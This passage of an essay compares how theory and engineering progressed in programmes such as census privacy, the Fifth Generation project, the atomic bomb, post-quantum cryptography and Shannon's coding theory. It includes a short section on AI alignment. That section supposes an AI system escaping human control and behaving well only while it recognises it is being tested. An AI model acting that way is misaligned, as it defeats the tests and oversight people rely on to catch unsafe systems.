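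The total budget was harder to set by calculation. In April 2021 the Bureau published test data with an ε of 12.2. Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that such data could prevent mapmakers from making district populations as equal as courts expect. Using reconstructed data for Texas, Cohen, Duchin and colleagues had earlier found in *Census TopDown* that mapmakers could still balance districts adequately and detect racially polarised voting. In June the Bureau raised ε to 19.61 for the final redistricting data. Since e^19.61 is more than 300 million, the formal guarantee is very weak, though it is a worst-case limit covering all the tables together and the actual risk may be much lower. Critics could reasonably say that the Bureau gave up much of the protection differential privacy is meant to provide, even though it still used the method.

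States got their data in August 2021, more than four months late, mainly because the pandemic had delayed the count. The privacy system contributed little to that delay. The Bureau published more detailed tables only in 2023, nearly two years later than their equivalents after the 2010 census, partly because it was still adjusting the system. In late 2022 it also concluded that the science was not ready for a differentially private version of its yearly American Community Survey, and it kept using older methods for that survey.

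### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, says it cost ¥54 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. Its planners had hoped for machines that could hold conversations, reason from large stores of knowledge, and translate between languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

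The project's leaders bet that all this could be built on logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer gives the computer facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions, and the computer deduces what follows. Given that Ann is Bob's parent, Bob is Cara's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can deduce that Ann is Cara's grandparent. Proving one statement often requires proving several smaller ones, which separate processors might do at the same time. Robert Kowalski (2009), one of the founders of logic programming, saw great potential in this match between logic and parallel computers. His article, *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, dates from the project's early years, and the publisher later put it online.

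Some of the theory was well developed. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, dated from 1972 and had a clear mathematical basis. But Prolog tries one possibility at a time and goes back if it fails, which is hard to spread over many processors. The project's researchers developed new languages, GHC and KL1, in which a program commits to one possibility as soon as certain conditions hold. These ran well in parallel but lost Prolog's automatic search for alternative answers, which was part of the appeal of using logic. There was also no theory of how a machine could get enough knowledge, as logical statements, to understand ordinary conversation.

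By 1992 the project had built prototype machines that could make 100 million logical inferences per second, the bottom of the range its planners had wanted. Tärnlund's *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* called the results outstanding and listed several applications, including legal reasoning. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) praised the project for showing that logic could be a single efficient framework for both machines and software. A researcher who had spent a year at the project's institute wrote the *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992). These reviewers were well qualified to judge the technical work, but as specialists in logic and logic programming they also had reasons to welcome a success.

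Few people outside the project used the machines. Ordinary processors became faster and cheaper every year, which made it hard to justify special hardware, and the ministry gave the software away. Whether the project failed depends on the goal. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, defines the technical goal as developing technologies for parallel inference, and the project met that goal roughly on schedule. Ueda designed GHC, so this is an insider's view. The project failed if judged by the original plans for machines that could converse and translate, or by whether practitioners relied on the results. AI systems eventually learned to converse and translate through neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, with very little logic programming.

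### Machine translation before 1966

Early researchers on machine translation had no official deadline, but they made confident forecasts, and the American government paid for much of their work. In January 1954 a team from IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer translating Russian sentences into English. The system used only 250 words and six grammar rules (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). The demonstration was on the front page of the *New York Times* the next day, and Hutchins (1994), in *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954*, thinks it may be the most influential publicity machine translation has ever had. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that computers might be translating material in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

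Researchers disagreed about what to do next. The Georgetown group wrote rules, tried them on real texts, and added more when something went wrong. Others, especially at MIT and Harvard, thought that good translation would first require a much better theory of grammar and meaning. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that even such a theory would not be enough. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen." A person realises that the pen is a child's playpen, because a box won't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought there was no practical way to give a machine all the world knowledge such sentences require.

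By 1964 the sponsors were worried about the lack of progress and set up a committee, ALPAC. Its 1966 report concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It recommended supporting linguistics as a science instead of expecting useful translation soon. Hutchins says in *ALPAC* (1996) the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years.

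Hutchins doubts the common view that the early work simply failed. The US Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the European nuclear agency Euratom were already using translation systems. The output was poor, but many readers only needed a rough idea of a Russian paper quickly. Peter Toma, who had worked at Georgetown, went on to develop SYSTRAN, which the Air Force adopted in 1970. ForkLog quotes Toma as recalling that SYSTRAN still used many algorithms from the 1960s long afterwards. The people who wrote rules and tested them therefore produced something usable after about 16 years, when those who wanted the linguistic theory first still did not have it.

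Much better translation came from a different kind of theory. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers took the records of Canada's parliament, which exist in both English and French, and used them to estimate probabilities. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e).

The first term measures how natural e is as English, and the second how likely a translator would be to turn e into f. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which dates from the eighteenth century, and Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that translation might be like breaking a code. The mathematics behind the statistical approach was therefore largely available in 1954, but researchers lacked the computers and the large collections of translated text to use it. In the 2010s neural networks replaced these statistical systems and improved greatly on them.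 A programme can fail even when a usable theory is available, because it is working on a different theory or can't yet test the right one.

### Does maturity at start predict success?

| Programme | Date and who set it | Maturity at start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum auctions | July 1994, Congress | Partial | Delivered in time, in about a year |
| Apollo's navigation filter | End of the 1960s, President Kennedy | High | Delivered in time, about 8 years after Kalman's paper |
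| Census privacy | March 2021, Congress | Partial | Delivered about 5 years after work began, late mainly because of the pandemic |
| Fifth Generation: fast inference machines | 1992, Japanese government | Partial | Prototypes delivered in time, but few people used them |
| Fifth Generation: conversation and translation | 1992, Japanese government | Low | Not delivered |
| Machine translation | 1957 to 1959, researchers' forecast | Low | Rough translation by 1970, good translation decades later |

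Engineers at least built what they had planned when maturity was high or partial, but not when it was low, as we would expect if maturity mattered. The Fifth Generation and the Census Bureau are especially informative because each had both outcomes within one organisation. Japan's engineers met a speed target for logical inference but not the goals that depended on understanding language. The Bureau could use differential privacy to protect a simple population count, but postponed using it for a more complicated survey because the science wasn't ready.

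This is still weak evidence. If we count the auctions, Apollo and the census as successes and the other two programmes as failures, the three most mature programmes are also the three successful ones. That would happen 10 percent of the time even if maturity had nothing to do with success, because there are ten ways to choose three programmes from five. Hindsight also influences the ratings. In 1982 an outsider could easily have rated logic programming as mature, because Prolog worked and had a sound mathematical basis. It looks immature now because we know that logic was not enough for conversation. A rating is useful in a forecast only if the rater specifies what the theory is mature enough for.

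The size and flexibility of the goal could also explain the results. An auction is a set of rules, and a navigation filter is a few equations in a much larger system. The FCC could drop package bidding and still hold an auction, and the Bureau could accept weaker privacy and still publish a census. These compromises let them finish even though the theory was incomplete. The goal of high-quality translation couldn't be simplified in a similar way, although customers who settled for rough translation did get something useful.

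The successes are also less theory-first than they look. Congress did not require anyone to make a discovery about auctions before licences were sold, and NASA was looking for any method that would get a crew to the Moon. In both cases, people with a practical problem found a theory that others had already worked out. The Bureau did insist on a mathematical guarantee, but the definition it needed was already ten years old when Abowd took over. The Fifth Generation project and the theoretical side of machine translation were closer to theory-first programmes, and neither produced the intended engineering by the expected date. Of the five programmes, none that had to discover its basic concepts along the way met its date.

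## Theory-led programmes racing a threat of unknown date

A team racing a threat of unknown date can't tell what it has time to build. The FCC knew when its first auction had to open, so it could plan backwards from that date and drop package bidding. Suppose instead that a threat has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, and a team can build a rough defence in 6 years or a good one in 12. The chance that the threat doesn't arrive first is 0.95⁶, or 74 percent, for the rough defence and 0.95¹², or 54 percent, for the good one. If the team knew that the threat would arrive in year 13, it could spend 12 years on the good defence at no extra risk.

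Neither the scientists who developed the atomic bomb nor those who developed quantum-safe encryption knew how long they had. Such a deadline can also pass unnoticed. German commanders kept trusting the Enigma machine while Allied codebreakers read its messages for most of the Second World War.

### The atomic bomb

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read that Ernest Rutherford had called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would double at every step. He patented the idea in 1934 and later gave the patent to the British navy to keep it secret, but he didn't know which element would work. He tried several, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the navy suggesting that it withdraw the patent.

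That same week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up an odd result. Uranium they had bombarded with neutrons contained barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nuclei had split. Szilard had known exactly what property he needed, but the people who found an element with it were looking for something else.

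In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated how much uranium a bomb would need. Others had assumed tonnes because they were thinking of natural uranium, which is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that splits readily. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a bomb would need about 600 grams of pure uranium-235. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, about 80 times more, but an aircraft could carry either amount. They warned the British government in a memorandum that Germany might be working on such a bomb, and argued that the best protection was to have one too.

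By then physicists knew why a bomb should work. After 80 doublings, a chain reaction in uranium-235 would split nearly a kilogram of it in under a millionth of a second. But nobody had separated more than a trace of uranium-235. The Americans, who ran most of the work from 1942, couldn't tell which method of separation would succeed, so they built plants for three methods at once. They also built reactors to make plutonium, another element that could sustain a chain reaction. The project cost about $2 billion, and most of that went on these plants.

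The plutonium effort nearly failed. The simplest bomb fires one piece of material down a gun barrel into another. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, found that plutonium from reactors gives off so many stray neutrons that the pieces would blow apart before they fully met. The laboratory gave up on the plutonium gun that July. Seth Neddermeyer had been leading a small group since 1943 on implosion, an alternative in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode. Ordinary explosives would squash the ball unevenly, so the engineers combined fast and slow explosives into 32 "lenses" that bent the blast waves inwards, and learned to fire them all at almost the same instant. They practised on ordinary metals, and the complete device worked at the first attempt on 16 July 1945.

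Theory time was six and a half years counting from Szilard's idea, but only 15 months counting from the discovery of fission. Translation time was just over five years. Szilard started when the theory was immature and got stuck, whereas the engineers who began in earnest in 1942 had most of the physics they needed.

Germany had begun its own uranium project in 1939. By 1942 its army had decided that a bomb was unlikely to affect the war, and the project stayed small. German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The Allies didn't know this until November 1944, when an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. Germany surrendered the following May, ten weeks before the test in New Mexico.

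The Allied programme produced a bomb first, but Germany never built one. The bomb came too late to play any part in the war against Germany, which was the reason Frisch and Peierls had given for starting. The fairest entry in a sample would be "delivered", with a note that the deadline never came. The case shows how fast a rich government can turn mature physics into engineering, but we don't know whether that would have been fast enough against a serious rival.

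### Quantum-safe cryptography

Public-key encryption lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. The first practical method, RSA, dates from 1978 and relies on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that people have studied factoring for about 350 years. A newer method, elliptic curve cryptography, relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys.

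In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. For example, 15 can be factored using the remainders left when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half that period gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share factors with 15, and these are the 3 and 5 we want. An ordinary computer would take impractically long to find the period for a 617-digit number, the size that RSA commonly uses. Shor's algorithm could find it efficiently on a large quantum computer, but nobody has yet built one.

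Cryptographers needed problems that would be hard for quantum computers too. The leading candidates came from lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that solving randomly chosen cases of one lattice problem is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of another. This matters because encryption keys are chosen at random, and a problem that is hard in its worst cases can be easy in most others.

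In 2005 Oded Regev introduced a more convenient problem called learning with errors. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers (3, 5), and we keep only remainders after dividing by 17. An honest list of equations might include

2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11 and 1 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 6 (the remainder of 23).

Anyone who saw several of these could recover the secret with school algebra. Regev's version adds a small random error to each answer, so the list might show 12 and 5 instead. With hundreds of unknowns, the usual method of combining equations also combines the errors until they hide the answer. Regev proved that an efficient way to solve random cases would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the worst cases of well-studied lattice problems. The guarantee holds only if those lattice problems are hard, which nobody has proved.

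Governments began to act about ten years later. In 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spy agency, changed its advice on encryption. In 2005 it had urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Now it advised those who hadn't yet moved not to spend much on doing so, and to prepare for quantum-resistant methods instead, as Bellovin recounts on SMBlog. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, opened an international competition in 2016. It accepted 69 entries, published the designs and invited everyone to attack them.

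Some candidates survived for years before researchers broke them. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a key for the smallest version of Rainbow, one of seven finalists, in a weekend. That July, weeks after NIST kept a scheme called SIKE for further study, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. The idea behind SIKE had withstood 11 years of scrutiny, and the attack used a theorem published in 1997.

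NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two of them use lattices: ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. The standards came 30 years after Shor's algorithm. The first 11 of those years were theory time, if we count Regev's problem as the usable theory. The competition began eight years before the standards were published, when the theory was already mature.

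### The position in late 2026

Engineers have made much more progress on key exchange than on signatures. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM and that the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that MITRE, an American research organisation, found signatures lagging.

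The migration deadlines are political guesses about when the threat will arrive. A presidential order of June 2026 requires American agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-safe key exchange by 2030 and quantum-safe signatures by 2031, and to finish everything by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Google aims to finish by 2029, and new purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. Regulators keep choosing earlier dates, according to *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026), which covers 24 jurisdictions.

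One reason is that researchers keep finding ways to run Shor's algorithm with fewer resources. In *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World* (2015), the security expert Bruce Schneier guessed that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away, then disowned the figure in a note added to the post. The more recent estimates below give the number of physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, that an attacker would need. They come from *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026).

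| Target | Hardware | Date of estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048-bit | Superconducting | 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA, 2,048-bit | Neutral atoms | March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days |
| RSA, 2,048-bit | Cat qubits, a design that suppresses one kind of error | October 2026 | 22,593 | About 3 days |
| Elliptic curves, 256-bit | Superconducting | March 2026 | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
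| Elliptic curves, 256-bit | Neutral atoms | March 2026 | 26,000 | 10 days |

The rows assume different machines, some harder to build than others, so they don't form a single trend. But on similar superconducting hardware, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025, which would have brought the threat nearer even if no one had built a bigger computer.

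AI has added attacks of its own. In July 2026 Palo Alto Networks' *The AI-Quantum Convergence* (2026) described AI-found weaknesses in HAWK, a newer signature scheme. In November Anthropic gave outside cryptographers a set of results that included a quantum attack on structured lattices. These have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes encryption efficient, and both ML-KEM and ML-DSA use them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of those cryptographers, explains that for a fixed number of structured blocks of size n, the running time grows roughly as

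n^(c log n), where c is a constant,

which is far slower growth than they had expected. The standards keep n at 256, however, and at that size the attack would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the weakest versions. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. NIST (2026) remained confident in its standards, and CIRG advised people to continue migrating but to design systems so that they could replace any one method quickly.

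Another discovery may matter sooner. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American government agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed findings affecting some encryption in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but didn't say which methods were weaker. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) noted that the NSA told operators to look for uses of most elliptic curves but accepted RSA and two larger curves for now. Valsorda inferred that someone had found a way to use ordinary computers to attack 256-bit curves, which protect much of the web.

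That inference is plausible but uncertain. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA had not approved those curves for national security systems, so the list could be partly routine. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, called the matter urgent and a "big deal" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises the government for withholding the details and adds that the NSA has made AI companies stop such research for now. If Valsorda is right, the deadline for replacing one of the most common forms of encryption may have passed before most of its users had heard of a problem.

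### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, put the timing problem in a form that security planners still use. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to migrate to new encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer or some other advance breaks the old encryption. There is reason to worry if

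x + y > z.

The x is there because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. Someone who finishes migrating in y years will keep sending messages under the old system until then, and the last of those must stay secret for another x years. For signatures, x is usually close to zero because a forger has to act while people still trust the old method, so migration only has to finish before the threat arrives. This is why engineers gave priority to key exchange.

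For z, Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, surveyed 26 experts. Their average estimate of the chance of a quantum computer that could break RSA was 28 to 49 percent within 10 years and 51 to 70 percent within 15, depending on how one reads their answers. We can combine these figures with the American deadlines, counting from the end of 2026 and treating the survey as if it were new:

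| Case | x | y | x + y | Chance that the threat comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year secrets, migration finished in 2030 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 28–49% |
| Six-year secrets, migration finished in 2035 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 51–70% |
| One-year secrets, migration finished in 2035 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 28–49% |

Moving to quantum-safe encryption five years sooner cuts the risk for secrets that must be kept for six years from somewhat above 50% to somewhat below it. No move could be fast enough to protect the longest-lived secrets. Bellovin notes on SMBlog that the NSA wants to protect some information for 75 years or more. If a suitable quantum computer arrives in 2041, such a secret would have needed quantum-safe encryption by 1966, 12 years before RSA existed.

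These chances may well be too low. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) reported only 19 to 34 percent within 10 years, so expert opinion has been moving quickly, though with so few respondents, part of the rise could be noise. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Security & PQC*, points out that the latest survey closed before the low qubit estimates of 2026, included nobody based in China, and covered only RSA, although elliptic curves need fewer qubits to break. Most of those who answered a question about secret research thought it could bring the date forward by two years or more. If ordinary computers can already break 256-bit curves, z is about zero for anyone still relying on them, and the inequality holds even for secrets that last a week.

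Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, warned that reducing y by rushing the migration would be expensive and disruptive and would leave new vulnerabilities. Quantum-safe cryptography belongs in a sample as "unfinished" because its users are still exposed, even though its designers probably produced standards before the quantum threat arrived.

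### How alignment compares

Bomb designers and cryptographers both knew what they were trying to make. Frisch and Peierls could describe a weapon by its weight and the size of its explosion. Cryptographers define security by a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted, and guesses which it is. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. Alignment is usually described as acting in line with human intentions or values, which gives engineers no comparable way to tell whether they have succeeded.

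A defender of agent foundations could reply that the purpose of deconfusion is to find such a definition. The history of cryptography supports this reply to some extent, because Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave the first version of that definition only in 1982, after the invention of public-key encryption. But alignment theorists still have to complete this step, which cryptographers had finished 12 years before Shor's algorithm created a new threat.

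The cryptographers and bomb designers also had good tests. Los Alamos could try out the explosive lenses without plutonium and then set off a complete bomb in a desert. Outsiders could attack SIKE without endangering anyone, because few people relied on it yet. Passing such a test proved less than failing it, since SIKE went unbroken for 11 years before an attack succeeded, but each failure was clear and everyone could learn from it. Alignment researchers can test current models, but a full test of a system capable of escaping human control could itself cause the disaster, and a system that recognised the test might behave well only until it was over.

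Adoption was easiest for the bomb, since one government paid for it and used it. Nearly everyone who makes or runs a computer system needs to act to adopt quantum-safe encryption. But a few browser makers and server operators could protect a large share of web traffic, and governments can refuse to buy products that lack it. An organisation that delays mostly endangers itself and the people whose data it holds. Far fewer organisations would have to adopt the results of alignment research, because only a few companies can train the most powerful models. But if one of them declined, the others' safety measures might protect nobody.

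## Theory and engineering without a deadline: which came first

Most technologies have no deadline, and either theorists or engineers may finish first. Five well-known cases have dates good enough to compare. "Mature use" here means that ordinary practitioners could rely on the result.

| Technology | Usable theory | First working use | Mature use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines | 1824 to 1850s | 1712 | 1780s |
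| Longitude at sea, using the Moon | 1755 | 1761 | 1767 |
| Longitude at sea, using a clock | None needed | 1761 | Early 1800s |
| Error-correcting codes | 1948 | 1960s | 1990s |
| Stored-program computers | 1936 | 1948 | 1950s |
| Program verification | 1969 | 2005 to 2009 | Not yet |

We remember most of these cases because they succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate a success rate. They do show how far engineers got without theory and what theory added once it existed.

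### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in England. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a spray of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Scholars had understood air pressure since the 1640s, though it's unclear how much of their work Newcomen knew. Nobody at the time had a theory of how heat produces work.

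Engineers improved the design by measuring it. They compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water that an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. These figures are approximate:

| Engine | Duty | Share of the coal's heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's design, early 1700s | 5 million | 0.5% |
| John Smeaton's improved version, 1772 | 9.5 million | 1% |
| James Watt's engines, 1780s | 20 million | 2% |
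| Average Cornish mine engine, mid-1840s | 70 million | 7% |

Smeaton built a small test engine and changed one part at a time. In Cornwall, where coal was expensive, mine engineers began publishing the duty of each engine in 1811 and copied whatever worked best, including higher-pressure steam.

Sadi Carnot published his theory in 1824, but few people noticed it until Émile Clapeyron restated it ten years later. William Thomson and Rudolf Clausius corrected it around 1850. Carnot imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to move heat from a cold place to a hot one. If some other engine were more efficient, it could drive the ideal engine backwards and still have work left over, without using any fuel. Since this is impossible, no engine can beat the ideal one. In modern form, the limit is

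maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot),

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the steam is at 100°C and the condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16 percent. Heating the steam to 180°C, which takes about ten times atmospheric pressure, raises it to 31 percent. The Cornish engineers had already found that high pressure saved coal, and Carnot's theory explained why.

Theory later helped engineers find a different kind of engine. Rudolf Diesel learned thermodynamics as a student in Munich and in 1893 published a plan for an engine that would come close to Carnot's ideal. His planned cycle turned out to be impractical, and he had to change it. By 1897 he had an engine with an efficiency of about 26 percent, far better than any steam engine of the time. This was four years after he published his plan and nearly half a century after Carnot's theory was corrected.

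Theory did less for boiler safety. High pressure makes an engine more efficient, but Watt avoided it because it also makes the boiler more dangerous. Engineers could estimate the stress in a boiler's wall with a simple formula (pressure times radius, divided by thickness), but the estimate was little use if the iron was bad or the rivets had corroded. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to burst boilers on purpose, and found evidence against a popular theory that explosions came from water breaking down into hydrogen. Even so, more than 1,300 boilers a year were exploding in the United States by 1910. In 1915, about 200 years after Newcomen's engine, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a code for materials, joints and safety valves. States gradually made it law, and explosions became much rarer. Thermodynamics explained why a bursting boiler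 does so much damage, but most of the improvement came from testing, inspection and better steel.

### Longitude at sea

Astronomers and clockmakers competed to solve the longitude problem. A navigator who knows the time in Greenwich can work out longitude, because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour. If the Sun is at its highest when it is 3 p.m. in Greenwich, the ship is 45 degrees west. The navigator can get Greenwich time from an accurate clock or from the Moon, which moves past the stars by about half a degree an hour. To use the Moon, the navigator measures the angle between it and a star, then looks up the Greenwich time predicted for that angle.

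In 1675 Charles II founded the Royal Observatory at Greenwich to improve the tables of the Moon and stars so that sailors could find their longitude. The king had named the missing knowledge and its practical purpose, so this programme meets the inclusion rule for a fair sample.

Finding longitude from the Moon was hard because any error in the Moon's predicted position produces an error about 30 times as large in longitude. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity explained the Moon's motion in principle, but the Sun and the Earth both pull on the Moon, and his predictions could be wrong by ten arcminutes, enough to misplace a ship near the equator by 300 nautical miles. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed changing the law of gravity, then found that the error came from his own approximation. The German astronomer Tobias Mayer took equations from Leonhard Euler and adjusted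 their numbers to fit observations. The tables Mayer sent to London in 1755 were usually accurate to about one arcminute.

In 1714 Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea that was accurate to half a degree after a voyage to the West Indies. For a clock, that meant an error of no more than two minutes in about six weeks. John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, began work on a sea clock in about 1730. He built three large machines before finishing a watch, now called H4, in 1759. On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, it was wrong by about 5 seconds after 81 days, once the navigators had allowed for its known daily error.

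Officials tested two ways of finding longitude at sea, John Harrison's watch and Tobias Mayer's lunar tables, on a voyage to Barbados in 1764. The watch was wrong by 39 seconds, equivalent to about 10 nautical miles. The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, using Mayer's tables, was off by about 30 nautical miles.

Harrison's method was more accurate and took about 30 years to develop. The astronomers took 80 years to produce usable tables for their lunar method, and another 12 passed before Maskelyne's *Nautical Almanac* made it practical by reducing the calculation from hours to about 30 minutes. But the first copy of H4 took more than two years to make and cost £450, whereas the lunar method required only a book and an instrument for measuring angles. Many navigators relied on the lunar method until cheaper chronometers spread in the early nineteenth century, and some continued to check their chronometers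 against it. A sample should therefore record the astronomers' work as "delivered", with a theory time of 80 years and a translation time of 12. Both they and Harrison would have missed a 1750 deadline.

### Shannon's limit

Claude Shannon's theory of information came before the engineering. When he published it at Bell Labs in 1948, engineers generally thought the only way to make errors very rare on a noisy line was to use more power or send messages much more slowly.

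Suppose a communication line flips 11 percent of the bits at random. If you send each bit three times and go with the majority, the error rate falls to 3.4 percent, but the message takes three times as long. Sending each bit five times lowers the error rate to 1.1 percent. Making errors vanishingly rare this way would slow transmission almost to a stop.

Shannon proved that this is unnecessary. Every noisy channel has a capacity, C. For a line that flips each bit with probability p,

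C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With p = 0.11, C is almost exactly 0.5. For any rate below C, there is a code that makes errors as rare as you like if the blocks are long enough. On this line, slightly more than two transmitted bits per message bit would be enough, whether you wanted one error in a thousand or one in a billion.

Shannon proved the theorem by imagining codes chosen at random, so his proof gives no method for building a good one. He showed that the average error across all of them becomes tiny as the blocks get longer. At least one code must be as good as the average, so a good code exists. But a random code has no pattern to help the receiver decode it. With blocks of 1,000 bits, the receiver would have to compare what arrived with nearly 2⁵⁰⁰ possible messages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers needed codes that had enough structure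 to decode quickly but still performed almost as well as random ones.

Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, published the first important family of codes in 1950. One of them adds three check bits to every four message bits and can correct any single error. He wanted a way to correct errors because a Bell Labs computer kept abandoning his weekend calculations when it detected one. People disagree about whether he needed Shannon's theory. An engineer could have found this code by hand, but telegraph operators had dealt with noisy lines for about a century without producing anything like it.

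When the Voyager 2 probe reached Uranus in 1986, it was using codes that needed less than twice the minimum power Shannon's theory allows. In 1960 Robert Gallager had invented codes that could do much better, but the computers of the time were too slow to use them well, and most engineers forgot them. In 1993 Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux presented turbo codes, which needed only about 17 percent more power than the minimum. They had found these codes largely by experimenting with decoders, and many coding theorists didn't believe the result until others reproduced it. Researchers then returned to Gallager's codes and by 2001 had designed one that was theoretically within 0.1 percent of the minimum.

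The translation time is 45 years if we count Shannon's theory as usable in 1948. But a theory arguably isn't usable until it tells engineers what to build, and by that standard most of those years were spent on theory. Engineers still benefited during that time, because they could use weaker codes and knew how much room for improvement remained.

### Turing and the first computers

Alan Turing published his theory of computation in 1936, and the first stored-program computer ran in 1948. Even critics of theory-first research tend to accept this as a case of theory coming first, but historians disagree about whether the builders got the idea from Turing.

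Turing was working on a question from David Hilbert, who wanted a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any mathematical statement follows from given axioms. To prove that no such procedure exists, Turing had to define a mechanical procedure precisely, as the compiler researcher Zoe Paraskevopoulou explains in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). His definition was an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. He also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and imitates that machine. Like this universal machine, a stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so users can give it a new task without rewiring it.

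Martin Davis and Jack Copeland have argued that Turing's idea guided the builders. John von Neumann, who wrote an influential description of a stored-program computer in June 1945, had known Turing at Princeton. The physicist Stanley Frankel recalled that von Neumann had told him to read Turing's paper in about 1943 or 1944 and had credited Turing with the fundamental idea. The mathematician Max Newman, whose lectures had introduced Turing to Hilbert's problem, set up the computing laboratory in Manchester, where the first stored-program computer ran. Freddie Williams, who led the building of that machine, said that Newman explained to him how a computer works. Turing himself designed a computer for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1945.

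Historians including Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley think engineering needs are enough to explain the design. ENIAC, an American machine completed in 1945, could do 5,000 additions a second, but its operators might spend days plugging in cables to set up a new problem. Fast electronics needed instructions to arrive just as fast, so it made sense to keep them in a fast memory. J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's designers, wrote about storing instructions on magnetic discs or drums in early 1944, before von Neumann joined the discussions. Von Neumann's report does not cite Turing. In Berlin, Konrad Zuse had a programmable computer working by 1941 without having read Turing's paper, although it took its instructions from punched film rather than from memory.

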